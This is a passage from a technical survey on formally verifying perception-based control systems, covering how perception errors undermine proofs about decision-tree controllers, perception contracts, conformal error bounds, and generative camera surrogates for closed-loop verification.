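Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to safety. A module that always reports the obstacle 2 metres too far away is safe here if it never misses a frame. Another module might be accurate to within 10 centimetres on 998 frames out of 1,000 but overestimate the distance by 4 metres on the other two. Its average error is much smaller, but it can cause a crash if the two bad frames are consecutive and occur just as braking should begin. The direction of the error also matters, because underestimating the distance only makes the car stop early.

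Slow processing has the same effect as an overestimate. If the module takes 0.1 seconds to analyse an image, the distance it reports is 2 metres too long by the time the tree uses it, which alone takes up two thirds of the margin.

### Noise grows in speeds and accelerations

The braking tree depends on a single measured quantity. Other trees also use speeds. A perception module usually has to calculate these from positions in successive images, which amplifies the errors in those positions.

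Suppose each position has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, as in the Pong calculation in Section 6. The same method gives velocity an error of 3 × √(1² + 1²), or about 4.2. Acceleration is the difference between two velocities, and jerk is the difference between two accelerations. The last column shows a gentler case, where the module is always right to within half a pixel, as if it simply rounded to the nearest one:

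| Feature | Calculation from positions p₀ (now), p₁, p₂, p₃ | Standard deviation with 3-pixel noise | Largest error with half-pixel rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | p₀ | 3 | 0.5 |
| Velocity | p₀ − p₁ | 4.2 | 1 |
| Acceleration | p₀ − 2p₁ + p₂ | 7.3 | 2 |
| Jerk | p₀ − 3p₁ + 3p₂ − p₃ | 13.4 | 4 |

The units are pixels, pixels per frame, pixels per frame squared and pixels per frame cubed. In physical units the error can grow more sharply. If the braking car measured its distance every 0.1 seconds, with an independent error of 1 metre each time, and calculated its speed from two successive measurements, the speed would have an error of √2 / 0.1, or about 14 metres per second, compared with a true speed of only 20 metres per second.

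VIPER's Pong tree uses all four kinds of feature, and the radii that Bastani and colleagues certified for it, 0.5 to 2.8, look small beside these errors, but the comparison depends on the units. A radius of 2.8 means that the action stays the same if every feature changes by up to 2.8 at once, each in its own unit. Bastani and colleagues don't name the units, but they can't have scaled all the features to run from 0 to 1, because then a radius could hardly exceed 1. Pixels and frames are the natural choice for features extracted from a game screen, and the comparison is fair if they used those.

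On that reading, 3-pixel noise often moves the tree's input outside the certified region. The error in the paddle's jerk would stay within the largest radius of the five test states, 2.8, in only about 17% of frames, and within the smallest, 0.5, in about 3%. Rounding to the nearest pixel can change the jerk by up to 4, so rounding alone could exceed the radius at all five states.

Outside the certified region, the certificate no longer applies, but the action may stay the same, because the radius describes the worst combination of errors and the tree may not even test the jerk in a given situation. The tree won every rally with features extracted from real screens, so the extraction errors in Atari were evidently harmless. But Atari screens are unusually clean, and a camera filming physical objects would produce more noise.

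The growth also depends on the errors being independent. If a detector always places the ball 3 pixels too high, the error cancels out and the velocity is exact. Measuring the velocity over five frames instead of one cuts the random error from 4.2 to about 0.8 pixels per frame, but after a bounce the result mixes the old direction with the new one until five frames have passed. Reducing the noise this way therefore adds delay, which in the braking example leaves less distance in which to stop.

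### Robust decisions can still lead to a crash

Better perception could keep the errors within the certified radii, but that wouldn't prove the tree is safe. Bastani and colleagues computed the radii at five random states, and each radius applies only to states within that distance of the one where it was computed.

Robustness also concerns only whether the action changes, not whether it is right. A braking tree that always outputs "keep driving" has an unlimited radius in every state. A tree that sometimes brakes has a boundary between the states where it drives on and the states where it brakes, and the radius at that boundary is zero. The car in the example has to cross the boundary to stop in time. At 35 metres its tree has a radius of 5 metres, so a constant overestimate of 4 metres passes the robustness check, but the same overestimate can cause a crash moments later.

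Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe, because small errors add up over a long run. But tools that check one decision at a time are more mature than tools that check the policy's repeated interaction with its environment, partly because checking single decisions doesn't require a model of the environment.

### Is it reasonable to start from the state?

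Bastani and colleagues argue that most verification needs a symbolic model anyway (Section 1), and they call the restriction to symbolic features reasonable for safety-critical systems. They also consider it reasonable to assume known dynamics, since engineers have dynamics models for most real robots, including the walking robot ATLAS. One of their peer reviewers found correctness the most compelling of the proved properties but objected that proving it requires a full model of the environment, which real-world applications typically lack.

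Both sides have a point because they are thinking of different things. Engineers can model a robot's joints and motors well, but they can't write down what a pedestrian will do next.

The defence is strongest where an instrument measures the feature directly. The heating trees in Section 1 need the room temperature, which a thermometer measures to within an error specified by its manufacturer. A robot can measure its joint angles in much the same way. In such systems, the loop in the proof is close to the real one. A camera and a neural network can estimate the same features, but without a comparable error specification.

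Assuming accurate perception is also common practice. According to *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), existing safety methods either assume perfect perception or require a mathematical model of how observations arise and how the agent perceives them. VIPER is in the first group, and its proofs are no weaker than others in that group. Calling its experiment "Atari Pong" overstates the guarantee only if a reader takes the name to include the screen.

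### "No collision" is not a property of pixels

A tree that tests pixels directly has no separate perception module, so it might seem to avoid the problem. Its loop is

x′ = f(x, c(camera(x, e))).

The module g is gone, but the camera function remains. To prove that the tree brakes in time, a verifier would have to know which images can occur when an obstacle is 28 metres away, for every kind of obstacle, light and weather. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) states that closed-loop verification works only if every component of the loop can be analysed. Verification tools have made good progress with neural controllers that receive a few state variables, but verification becomes difficult again when the controller receives images.

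Expressing the safety property in pixels as well would not avoid the need for the camera function, because a single image doesn't contain enough information. A full-size car 40 metres away and a half-size model of it 20 metres away can look identical to a camera. A car that needs 25 metres to stop can still avoid the first but not the second. Since the pixels are the same in both situations, no condition on them can mean "the car can still stop". Several frames can resolve the ambiguity, but only in combination with the car's own speed, which is part of the state.

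Researchers who verify camera-based systems therefore define safety over the state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) defines the failures to avoid, such as collisions, as a set of true states, and the image appears only as something that depends on the state. Hsieh and colleagues observe that a "lane" is hard to specify through pixel brightness, while the requirement that a car stay in its lane is easy to state. That requirement is roughly |d| < W/2, where d is the car's distance from the lane centre and W is the lane width.

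Without the state, one can still prove that a pixel tree's action stays the same when each pixel changes by no more than a small amount. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) argue in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that this kind of bound misses the structure of many real effects. A slight camera tilt changes a single number, the angle, but pixels along every edge in the image may change from dark to bright. A bound wide enough to include the tilted image would also include a huge number of images that no camera would produce, and a tree could hardly give the same action for all of them.

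Using a pixel tree also rules out a check that the two-part design allows. An engineer can compare the separate module's distance output with a tape measurement, but a pixel tree doesn't output a distance.

### What the partial proof is worth

A proof about the tree rules out errors in the tree's logic, such as the rare failures of the toy Pong and cart-pole trees in Section 1, which better perception would not have fixed.

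A failed proof is also useful because it identifies the states where problems start. König and colleagues retrained trees from such states on the mountain-car task, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. At first, they couldn't prove for any of the 12 trees that the car always reaches the goal within 200 steps. After at most five rounds of retraining, 53 of 60 runs ended with a full proof, compared with 46 of 60 when the retraining used ordinary starting states. On cart-pole, the average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but no tree reached 200, and the average reward fell from 496 to 423. The method makes trees safer in the model and does not depend on images.

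How much a proof reduces the total risk depends on whether failures come from the controller's logic or from errors in its inputs. In the experiment of Miao and colleagues, the controllers had no failures with true values and 45 with estimated ones, so a proof about the controllers would not have prevented any of the crashes or lane departures. For a system that works in clear weather with good sensors, the remaining failures are more likely to come from the controller's logic, so a proof is more useful.

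The proof also narrows the search for the cause of an accident. If the conditions of the proof held, the tree's threshold can't be at fault when the braking car hits something. Investigators can check whether the reported distance was too high, whether the module missed the obstacle, and whether the brakes delivered 8 m/s². They would have no such list of conditions for a single large network that goes from image to brake pedal.

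The proof is perhaps most useful for setting numerical limits on perception error. The formula for the remaining distance shows that the module may overestimate by up to 3 metres if it never misses a frame, or by up to 1 metre if it may miss one. If no available module is that accurate in fog, the engineer can raise the braking threshold from 30 metres to 35, which increases the margin from 3 metres to 8 but means stopping earlier than necessary. The choice between a better module and a more cautious tree then depends on how large the module's errors can get, which is a property of g that no analysis of the tree can establish.

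## Can a bound on perception error complete the proof?

An engineer can extend a proof about the tree to the whole system by bounding the error in the perception module's estimates. This method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, has two parts. The first proves that the loop is safe for every estimate within a stated range, and the second has to show that the module's estimates stay in that range.

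Let M(x) be the set of estimates that the module may output when the true state is x. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, call M a perception contract if it meets two conditions:

- Conformance: g(camera(x, e)) is in M(x) for every state x that the system can reach and every environment e in a chosen range.
- Sufficiency for safety: the loop stays safe even if the controller receives an arbitrary estimate from M(x) at every step.

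The usual way to prove the second condition is to find a set I of safe states that the system can't leave:

for every x in I and every z in M(x), f(x, c(z)) is in I.

This formula contains only the controller, the dynamics and M, so a verifier can check it. The conformance condition still contains the camera function, and the studies in this section test it on data instead of proving it. A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve but safety harder to prove.

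### A tree with a range of inputs

Trees suit this kind of proof. If each feature has a lower and an upper limit, the possible estimates form a box, and the possible actions are those of the leaves whose regions overlap the box. Comparing the limits with the tree's thresholds is enough to find those leaves in an axis-aligned tree, even the large Pong tree with 385 leaves. Doing the same for a neural network requires bounding its outputs over the whole box, which is the hard problem from Section 1.

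In the braking example from Section 7, if the module's distance estimate can be wrong by up to 2 metres in either direction, a true distance of 35 metres gives an estimate between 33 and 37, so the car keeps driving. At 27 metres, the estimate lies between 25 and 29, so the car brakes. The estimate can lead to either leaf of the tree only when the true distance is between 28 and 32 metres, and the verifier has to follow both actions in that range. The car stops in time with either action, since an error of 2 metres leaves a margin of at least 1 metre (Section 7).

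Missed detections are harder to include. If M(x) contains the output "no obstacle", the verifier must allow that output at every step, and it will find a run in which the module misses the obstacle until the car hits it. A useful contract would have to limit the number of consecutive misses and track that number in the state. The contracts below all bound numerical estimates and don't count misses.

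### Calculating the permitted error from the controller

Hsieh and colleagues built contracts for a simulated electric car that keeps its lane using LaneNet, a neural network that finds lane markings. Its controller is a short program that receives the car's distance d from the lane centre and its angle ψ to the lane. It calculates ψ + arctan(K·d / speed), where K is a constant, and limits the result to the largest possible steering angle. They constructed and tested M in five steps:

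1. They divided the states into cells, for example 0.3 metres of sideways position by 3 degrees of heading.
2. In each cell, they collected at least 300 simulated images and fitted a linear formula that predicts LaneNet's estimate from the true values. The result is the centre of M(x). It doesn't have to equal the true values, so it can absorb a consistent bias.
3. They searched for the estimate closest to this centre that would make the car violate the requirement at the next step. The radius of M(x) is just below that distance.
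4. They replaced the camera and LaneNet with a function that may return any value in M(x), and used CBMC, a verifier for C programs, to check the controller and vehicle code.
5. They measured how many of LaneNet's estimates on test images fell inside M(x).

Because of the third step, the permitted error depends on what the controller does with the estimate. For the braking tree, the same calculation allows any estimate when the true distance is 60 metres, because driving on for one more step is harmless there. Between 25 and 27 metres, a car that isn't yet braking has to start immediately, so only estimates of up to 30 metres are safe. At 27 metres, this permits an overestimate of 3 metres, the same limit as in Section 7.

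Because the method chooses M to be safe, only conformance can fail. When the cells were smallest, more than 90% of the estimates fell inside M(x) in several of them. Conformance also improved when the test images came only from two-lane roads, because LaneNet's estimates varied less. The pattern was much the same in a second case study, of a farm robot that steers between rows of corn or tobacco.

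Conformance was very poor in a band of cells that includes the centre of the lane. The requirement was that a combined measure of position and heading error never increase. When this error is already close to zero, almost any mistake increases it, so the permitted radius is nearly zero. The proof doesn't cover these states, where a well-controlled car spends most of its time. Hsieh and colleagues consider this a minor problem because a car in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead is in little physical danger. A weaker requirement, such as keeping the error below a small limit, would fit those states better.

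They also warn against treating the percentages as probabilities of safety. The test images sample positions and conditions uniformly, whereas a real car encounters some far more often than others.

### Searching for conditions in which the contract works

Li and colleagues (2023) reversed the order. They first fitted M(x) to contain a chosen share of the estimates, then searched for lighting conditions in which this M was enough for safety:

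```
conditions ← all lighting conditions under study
fit M to sampled estimates
repeat:
    compute all states the aircraft could reach if estimates stay in M
    if they all meet the requirement: report the conditions as safe
    if at some time none of them do: report a counterexample
    otherwise: split the starting states,
               remove conditions with large errors, and fit M again
```

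The main case study was a simulated aircraft landing by camera. It starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and has to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and angles. After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a set of lighting conditions in which the aircraft lands safely if every estimate stays in M.

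The set has an irregular shape. It excludes some conditions with good general lighting because glare from a low sun hid the key points. In dimmer light, the same low sun made the runway easier to see, and the system could land. An engineer could use a map of this set to decide when to allow automatic landings.

In the remaining conditions, 92.4% of the 40,000 sampled estimates fell inside M. To allow for sampling error, Li and colleagues (2023) used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

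true share ≥ measured share − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of samples. For δ = 0.001, the correction is slightly under one percentage point, so the true share is at least about 91.4%. Strictly, the inequality requires samples that played no part in fitting M, but with so many samples the difference is probably small.

The proof holds only if every estimate falls within M. Even along simulated landings, where conformance was higher, 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside M, an average of about 14 per landing. All 30 test landings still met the safety requirement, and only one left the set of states computed for the proof. The test landings suggest that the aircraft tolerates brief errors, but the proof does not establish this.

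In the second case study, a simulated drone flying through gates, measured conformance was only 72.4%, or 93.6% along the flights. Again, all 20 test flights were safe in the conditions the algorithm kept. In the conditions it removed, 19 of 20 flights failed, as did 8 of 10 landings in the first case study. The algorithm is therefore good at separating easy conditions from dangerous ones, even though its contracts don't fully hold.

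### Using the bound while the system runs

A moving car has no access to its true state x, so it can't look up M(x). It can instead use the inverse, which gives the true states that could have produced a given estimate. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a network to output an ellipsoid that should contain the true value. They tested it on a real quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. The ellipsoid missed the pad's true position in less than 0.2% of the test data. The quadcopter landed safely when its controller used the ellipsoids, while a controller without them failed.

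The test was fairly controlled, since the pad had a printed marker and a motion-capture system in the room supplied the quadcopter's own position. The method's theorem also covers only new data from the same distribution as the training data.

Miao and colleagues applied the idea to the driving scenarios from Section 7. For each estimate, a neural network generates a set of possible true states, and the controller assumes the most dangerous one is true. If the braking tree receives an estimate of 31 metres that could be wrong by 4 metres, it acts on 27 metres and brakes. If the bound were always 4 metres, this would be the same as raising the tree's threshold from 30 to 34 metres, but a learned bound can be narrow for some estimates and wide for others.

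The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. In those 33, the car took 2.8% longer on average to finish than it did with true values, so it wasn't just stopping whenever its state was uncertain. In the other 12, Miao and colleagues found that the true state was outside the set of possible states. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

Their theorem also requires that any action that is safe in the more dangerous of two states be safe in the less dangerous one. This is plausible for the distance to the car ahead, because braking for a close car is also safe for a distant one. It is doubtful for steering, because a car near the left edge of its lane has to steer right, but the same action could push a car near the right edge out of the lane. If the possible states include positions near both edges, no single "most dangerous" state gives an action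 that is safe in all of them.

### Bounds from conformal prediction

The contracts so far rely on measured shares of estimates. Conformal prediction turns a sample of past errors into a bound with a guaranteed probability, whatever the shape of the error distribution. Suppose we have N errors from a calibration set and sort them from smallest to largest. The bound is the error at position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

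where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A new error stays below this bound with probability at least 1 − α.

With 99 calibration errors and α = 0.01, the position is 99, so the bound is the largest error in the set. Each of the 100 errors, counting the new one, is equally likely to be the largest, so the new error exceeds all the calibration errors at most 1% of the time. This argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and new errors would not change their joint distribution.

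A closed-loop proof needs the bound to hold at every step. Suppose that it holds with 99% probability at each of 100 steps. The union bound, which states that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, gives

P(at least one failure) ≤ 100 × 0.01 = 1.

This guarantees nothing, and no formula that uses only the per-step error rate could do better. If every run has exactly one bad step, equally likely to be any of the 100, then each step is correct 99% of the time but every run has a failure. If the errors were independent, about 37% of runs would have no failure, but perception errors in successive images are rarely independent.

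To guarantee 99% over the whole run this way, each step can fail with probability at most 0.01/100 = 0.0001, so each step needs a bound that holds with 99.99% probability. Conformal prediction can give a finite bound at that level only with at least 9,999 calibration errors for each step. The bound will also be large because it depends on the worst of those errors.

Treating each run as one data point and recording only its largest error requires much less data. The largest errors from 99 runs are enough to set a bound that holds throughout a new run with 99% probability, however the errors within a run depend on one another. However, a single difficult moment then determines the bound for the whole run.

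### Different bounds for different states

Perception is often worse in some places than in others, so a single bound is unnecessarily loose in the easy ones. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, divide the states into M regions (M is now a number, not a contract) and record each run's largest error in each region. If the bound for each region may fail with probability α/M, the union bound gives

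P(error at step k ≤ η(xₖ) for every step k) ≥ 1 − α,

where η(xₖ) is the bound for the region that contains the state at step k. A verifier then computes every state that the system could reach with errors within these bounds. The true states stay inside the result for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α.

For a target of 95% with seven regions, each bound must hold with probability of about 99.3%. Splitting the same 5% allowance for failure over 90 time steps would require 99.94% per step.

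They tested the method on the mountain-car task. A neural network estimated the car's position from blurred images, although its training images had varied only in contrast, and a small neural controller also received the true speed. The table shows the greatest width that the computed range of positions reached within 90 steps, on a track 1.8 units long:

| Error bounds | Greatest width | Average computing time |
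|---|---|---|
| One bound for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 seconds |
| A separate bound for each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 seconds |
| Seven regions, chosen by a search algorithm | 0.115 | 5,249 seconds |

With one bound for all states, the computed range covers more than half of the track, which is too wide for most purposes. Dividing the states into seven regions, each with its own bound, makes the range about eight times narrower. In a follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), better tuning reduced the width of the time-based bounds to 0.177, which made the comparison with them less one-sided.

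The follow-up also contains the closest thing to a tree controller in this line of work. A simulated racing car, one tenth of full size, has to take a corner using 21 laser distances. A neural network and a filter estimate its heading error and its distance from the intended path, and the controller is a single test:

```
Is (estimated heading error + estimated distance error) greater than 0?
    yes → steer 15° to one side
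    no  → steer 15° to the other side
```

Geng and colleagues verified this three-node tree, which has one oblique test, for 50 steps, or five seconds of driving, with a target of 95%. In their best result by area, the car's possible positions all stayed at least about 21 centimetres from the walls. In 97.5% of the test runs, the error bounds held throughout.

That result took 212.5 hours to compute. The controller is a tiny tree, so each decision is easy to check, but inaccurate perception can still make the loop slow to verify. Whenever the possible values of the sum include zero, the car could steer either way, and the verifier has to follow both branches. The number of branches can double at every step, so the verifier merged similar ones to keep the total at or below 300. With a limit of 25, it finished in 49 hours, but the merged sets were larger and the guaranteed distance from the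 wall fell to 9 centimetres.

The 95% is also an average over runs. If fog occurs in 4% of runs, the bounds could fail in every foggy run without violating the guarantee. A stricter guarantee requires far more data. Even with a single region, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration runs.

### When calibration runs don't match new ones

Exchangeability is easy to lose in a closed loop because the controller affects which images the camera takes. Waite and colleagues therefore collected their calibration runs with the same controller and perception network that they verified. These runs include the unusual states that the car reaches because of earlier perception errors, which runs with perfect sensing would leave out. Blur was absent from the network's training images but present during calibration, so it was not a problem.

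If the proof fails and the engineer repairs the tree, the old calibration runs may no longer be valid. Suppose the repair raises the braking threshold from 30 to 35 metres. The car now brakes where it used to hold a steady speed, and braking tilts the camera forward. The old runs contain no images from a tilted camera at those distances, so the engineer has to collect new runs with the repaired tree, much as DAgger collects new data for each new student. Moving from a simulator to a real road causes the same problem on a larger scale, and Waite and colleagues leave that move to future work.

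Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, took another approach, which is to design the controller so that the system stays near the states in the training data. They assume that the perception error can't change abruptly as the system moves away from a training state. Let a be the largest error at the training states and S the most that the error can grow per metre of distance from them. Let D be the distance between the system's path without perception errors and the training states, and k the most that one metre of perception error can push the system off that path. Then

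error ≤ a + S × distance, and distance ≤ D + k × error.

Each quantity limits the other. If S × k is less than 1, combining the two gives

error ≤ (a + S × D) / (1 − S × k).

For example, with a = 0.1 metres, S = 0.2, D = 0.5 metres and k = 2, the error is at most 0.33 metres, and the system stays within 1.17 metres of the training data. The assumption about S must hold up to that distance. If a more sensitive controller raises k to 5, then S × k = 1 and there is no bound, because errors could push the system into places where perception is even worse.

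In tests with dashboard images from CARLA and a simple linear model of the vehicle's motion, controllers designed with this condition stayed close to the training data, while standard controllers left it and perception failed. The main weakness is the basic theory's assumption that an image depends only on the state, so a new image near a training state must resemble the old one. A change in the weather can break this assumption even if the car doesn't move. Dean and colleagues estimate S by sampling densely around the training states, which again gives evidence but not a proof.

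### The controllers in these studies

| Study | Controller | Evidence for the error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | short steering program | over 90% of estimates in the best cells |
| Li and colleagues (2023) | path-following controllers for an aircraft and a drone | 92.4% and 72.4% of estimates |
| Sun and colleagues | landing algorithm | over 99.8% of test data |
| Miao and colleagues | hand-designed steering and speed controllers | 91.2% of test data |
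| Waite and colleagues | neural network | target of 95% of whole runs |
| Geng and colleagues | neural network; one-test steering rule | target of 95% of whole runs |
| Dean and colleagues | linear controllers | growth of the error measured near training states |

The percentages in the first four rows count single estimates, so they are much weaker than the same percentages for whole runs.

None of these controllers is a tree distilled from a network that receives images. Contracts and conformal bounds would work with such a tree, since they only require a verifier that can determine the tree's actions over a range of estimates. The result of Dean and colleagues doesn't apply as easily, because it requires a linear controller, whose commands change in proportion to its inputs. A tree's action can switch from driving on to full braking when an estimate crosses a threshold by even a millimetre.

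## Can the camera and the perception network be brought into the proof?

The perception bounds in Section 8 come from sampling the network's estimates. A more ambitious approach includes the network itself, with all its weights, in the proof. Verifiers can bound a network's outputs over a range of inputs, but someone must first specify which images the camera can produce in each state.

No formula gives those images for a real camera (Section 7). Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, therefore use an image generator in place of the camera. They require a network to recognise every image of a car 5 metres ahead that the generator can produce, rather than every image of such a car. This requirement is precise because the generator is a mathematical function.

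A function that stands in for the camera in a proof is a camera surrogate. Let r(x, w) be the image that the surrogate produces in state x, where w is a short list of extra numbers that account for differences between images taken in the same state. The loop from Section 7 becomes

x′ = f(x, c(g(r(x, w)))).

Every part of this loop is a known function. Together, the surrogate r, the perception module g and the controller c map a few state variables and w to an action. The verifier still has to analyze the pixels, but r now limits how they can vary.

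### Surrogates built from geometry

In a structured scene, an engineer can write the surrogate by hand. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for an aircraft that lands by camera. It models the runway as two lines, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long, and each pixel as either black or white. A standard camera model uses the aircraft's position and pitch to calculate where any point on the runway appears in the image.

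Calculating where a point appears in a camera image requires dividing by the distance to the point, which the usual kind of network can't do exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image. Each description matches exactly one aircraft state, so a proof in the new coordinates also holds in the old ones. A network with hand-set weights can then work out which pixels the lines cross. They attach this network to the landing controller and use an existing verifier to check that the controller's actions are safe in each region of states.

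Estornell and colleagues handle scenes with several moving parts by giving each object its own outline and movement. In a two-link robot arm, for example, the first link rotates about a fixed point, while the second rotates and also moves with the end of the first. The method bounds each pixel's brightness by linear functions of the joint angles, then layers the objects into one image. The resulting bounds contain every image the model can produce in the given range of states.

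Geometry can also give a proved bound on perception error, which the contracts in Section 8 lacked. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) train networks that estimate the camera's position relative to a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign, with a certified bound on the error. The bound holds if the whole object is visible, the image differs from the ideal one only by a limited amount of pixel noise, and clearly different camera positions give different images. A tree that uses the distance to a stop sign could take this bound directly as its contract. The method would be much harder to apply to pedestrians, who are not flat and have no fixed shape.

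### Surrogates learned from images

For scenes too complicated to write down, researchers train the surrogate on recorded images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) introduced this approach in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to generate images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

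Their test case was a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A perception network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ from an image of only 8 by 16 pixels. A formula then uses these estimates to set the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The GAN generates images from the true p and θ and two extra numbers, so the combined GAN and perception network has only four inputs. Katz and colleagues distilled the GAN into a smaller network to make verification easier.

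They divided the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering angle over every image the surrogate can produce there, and the dynamics then determine which cells the aircraft could reach next. Cai and colleagues reran this method with the aircraft starting up to 10 metres off the centreline and up to 10 degrees off course. The set of reachable cells shrank towards the centreline and stopped changing after 22 seconds.

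This set was larger than necessary for two reasons. Within a step, the method pairs every state in a cell with every steering angle possible in that cell, although each state produces only some of those angles. Between steps, it rounds the result up to whole cells. Cai and colleagues reduced the first overestimate by analysing the network and the dynamics together, and the second by joining two or more steps into one large network before rounding. The final set shrank from 661 cells to 240.

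### The emergency-braking benchmark

Rounding causes much more trouble in the second benchmark of Cai and colleagues, where a car has to stop behind a stationary vehicle. The state consists of the distance to that vehicle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres per second. A perception network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 image, and a second network uses this estimate and the true speed to choose the braking force, 20 times per second. The grid divides these states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second.

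A car almost 60 metres from the obstacle and moving at less than 0.3 metres per second travels at most 1.5 centimetres in one step. But if it crosses into the next cell, rounding allows it to be anywhere in that cell, up to 0.6 metres closer. After about a hundred such steps, the car can reach the obstacle in the calculation. With single steps, Cai and colleagues couldn't prove any cell safe. Joining three steps gave proofs for 2,669 cells, and simulations found crashes from 3,463, but the other 3,868 cells (38.7%) remained undecided. Slowing the controller to 10 decisions per second left only 7.4% undecided, because the car moves further in each step, but it also made the controller slightly less safe.

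### A surrogate that produces one image per state

A GAN's extra numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which range of them matches real conditions. If the range is too wide, the proof has to cover images that no camera would produce. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (December 2025) describes a surrogate without these numbers, which produces exactly one image for each state.

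Its training gives more weight to the pixels that most influence the controller, which the researchers found by covering small patches of each image and measuring how much the controller's action changed. They also penalised any difference between the controller's actions on the generated image and on the real one. They tested the method on a braking car and three standard control tasks (cart-pole, mountain car and pendulum). The bounds on each system's safety were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

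The verifier splits a cell when it can't reach a verdict. Cutting a four-dimensional cell in half along every dimension creates 16 smaller cells, so cutting along only one takes less computation. If the cell seems to contain both safe and unsafe states, the method cuts it where simulations place the boundary between them. Otherwise, it simulates the two halves for each possible cut and chooses the cut that makes the controller's actions differ most between the halves. On cart-pole, this often means cutting along the cart's velocity. Velocity hardly affects whether the pole stays up over the short period of the proof, but it changes where the cart appears in later images.

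With 800 seconds of computing time, the method left 8.2% of the cart-pole starting states undecided, compared with 21.9% when the verifier cut every dimension. On the braking car it left 55.6% undecided, although the starting distances spanned only 2 metres and the proof covered only 20 steps, or two seconds.

### A surrogate with a movable sun

Removing w also removes lighting and weather. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reintroduces variation with a physical meaning. In the colour version of the braking benchmark, w is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The state determines the layout of the image, and w changes the brightness and contrast of its colour channels. The proof allows any sun height at every step, so it covers even sudden changes in height between frames.

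Their verification procedure, published in September, starts with the cheapest methods:

1. Simulate thousands of starting points in each cell. If one leads to a crash, mark the whole cell unsafe.
2. Calculate forwards which states the car could reach from each remaining cell, splitting the cell if the bounds are too loose.
3. If that fails, analyse several steps as one large network.
4. If the cell is still open, calculate backwards from the crash states and try to show that the car can't reach any state that leads to them.

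The table counts cells out of 10,000:

| Surrogate | Verifier | Proved safe | Crash found | Open | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new procedure resolved the whole greyscale benchmark, including the 38% that the previous best verifier had left unresolved. Working backwards resolved 3,774 of the cells, more than any other step. On the colour version, for which nobody had reported results at 20 decisions per second, the procedure resolved over 80% of the cells. It had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining cells, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

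A resolved cell isn't necessarily safe, and the procedure proved only 47% of the colour cells safe. But most of the crashes are probably unavoidable. The car can brake at no more than about 7.9 m/s², so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. By the same calculation, even full braking from the start can't prevent a crash in nearly a third of the grid.

### Real images that the surrogate can't produce

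A proof of this kind covers every image the surrogate can produce for the permitted values of w, but no real image outside that set. The colour surrogate was trained on images from one simulated town, with sun height as the only condition that varied, so the proof doesn't cover a wet lens, for example, or a pedestrian in front of the stationary car. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera it replaces.

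The simplest way to estimate the mismatch is to compare generated images with real or simulated camera images that the surrogate didn't train on. Akinwande and colleagues did this using structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images. Their colour model scored 0.82 and the GAN from the greyscale benchmark scored 0.45, so the complete proof is about the less realistic surrogate. The comparison may somewhat understate the GAN's realism, because its training images are unpublished and may have shown different scenes.

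Average image error can also be low when the one object that matters is missing. In *Action-Guided Reachability*, the braking images are 96 by 96 pixels, and the surrogate's mean squared error is 0.008 with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out an object of 8 by 8 pixels would add at most 0.007 to that error.

The same researchers therefore also compared the controller's actions on real and generated images, and the paths of the system with the camera and with the surrogate. On the mountain-car task, the three measures disagree:

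| Surrogate | Image error | Action error | Difference in path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 0.048 | 0.311 | 3.52% |
| One image per state, trained on images only | 0.002 | 0.248 | 3.05% |
| One image per state, trained on images and actions | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.07% |

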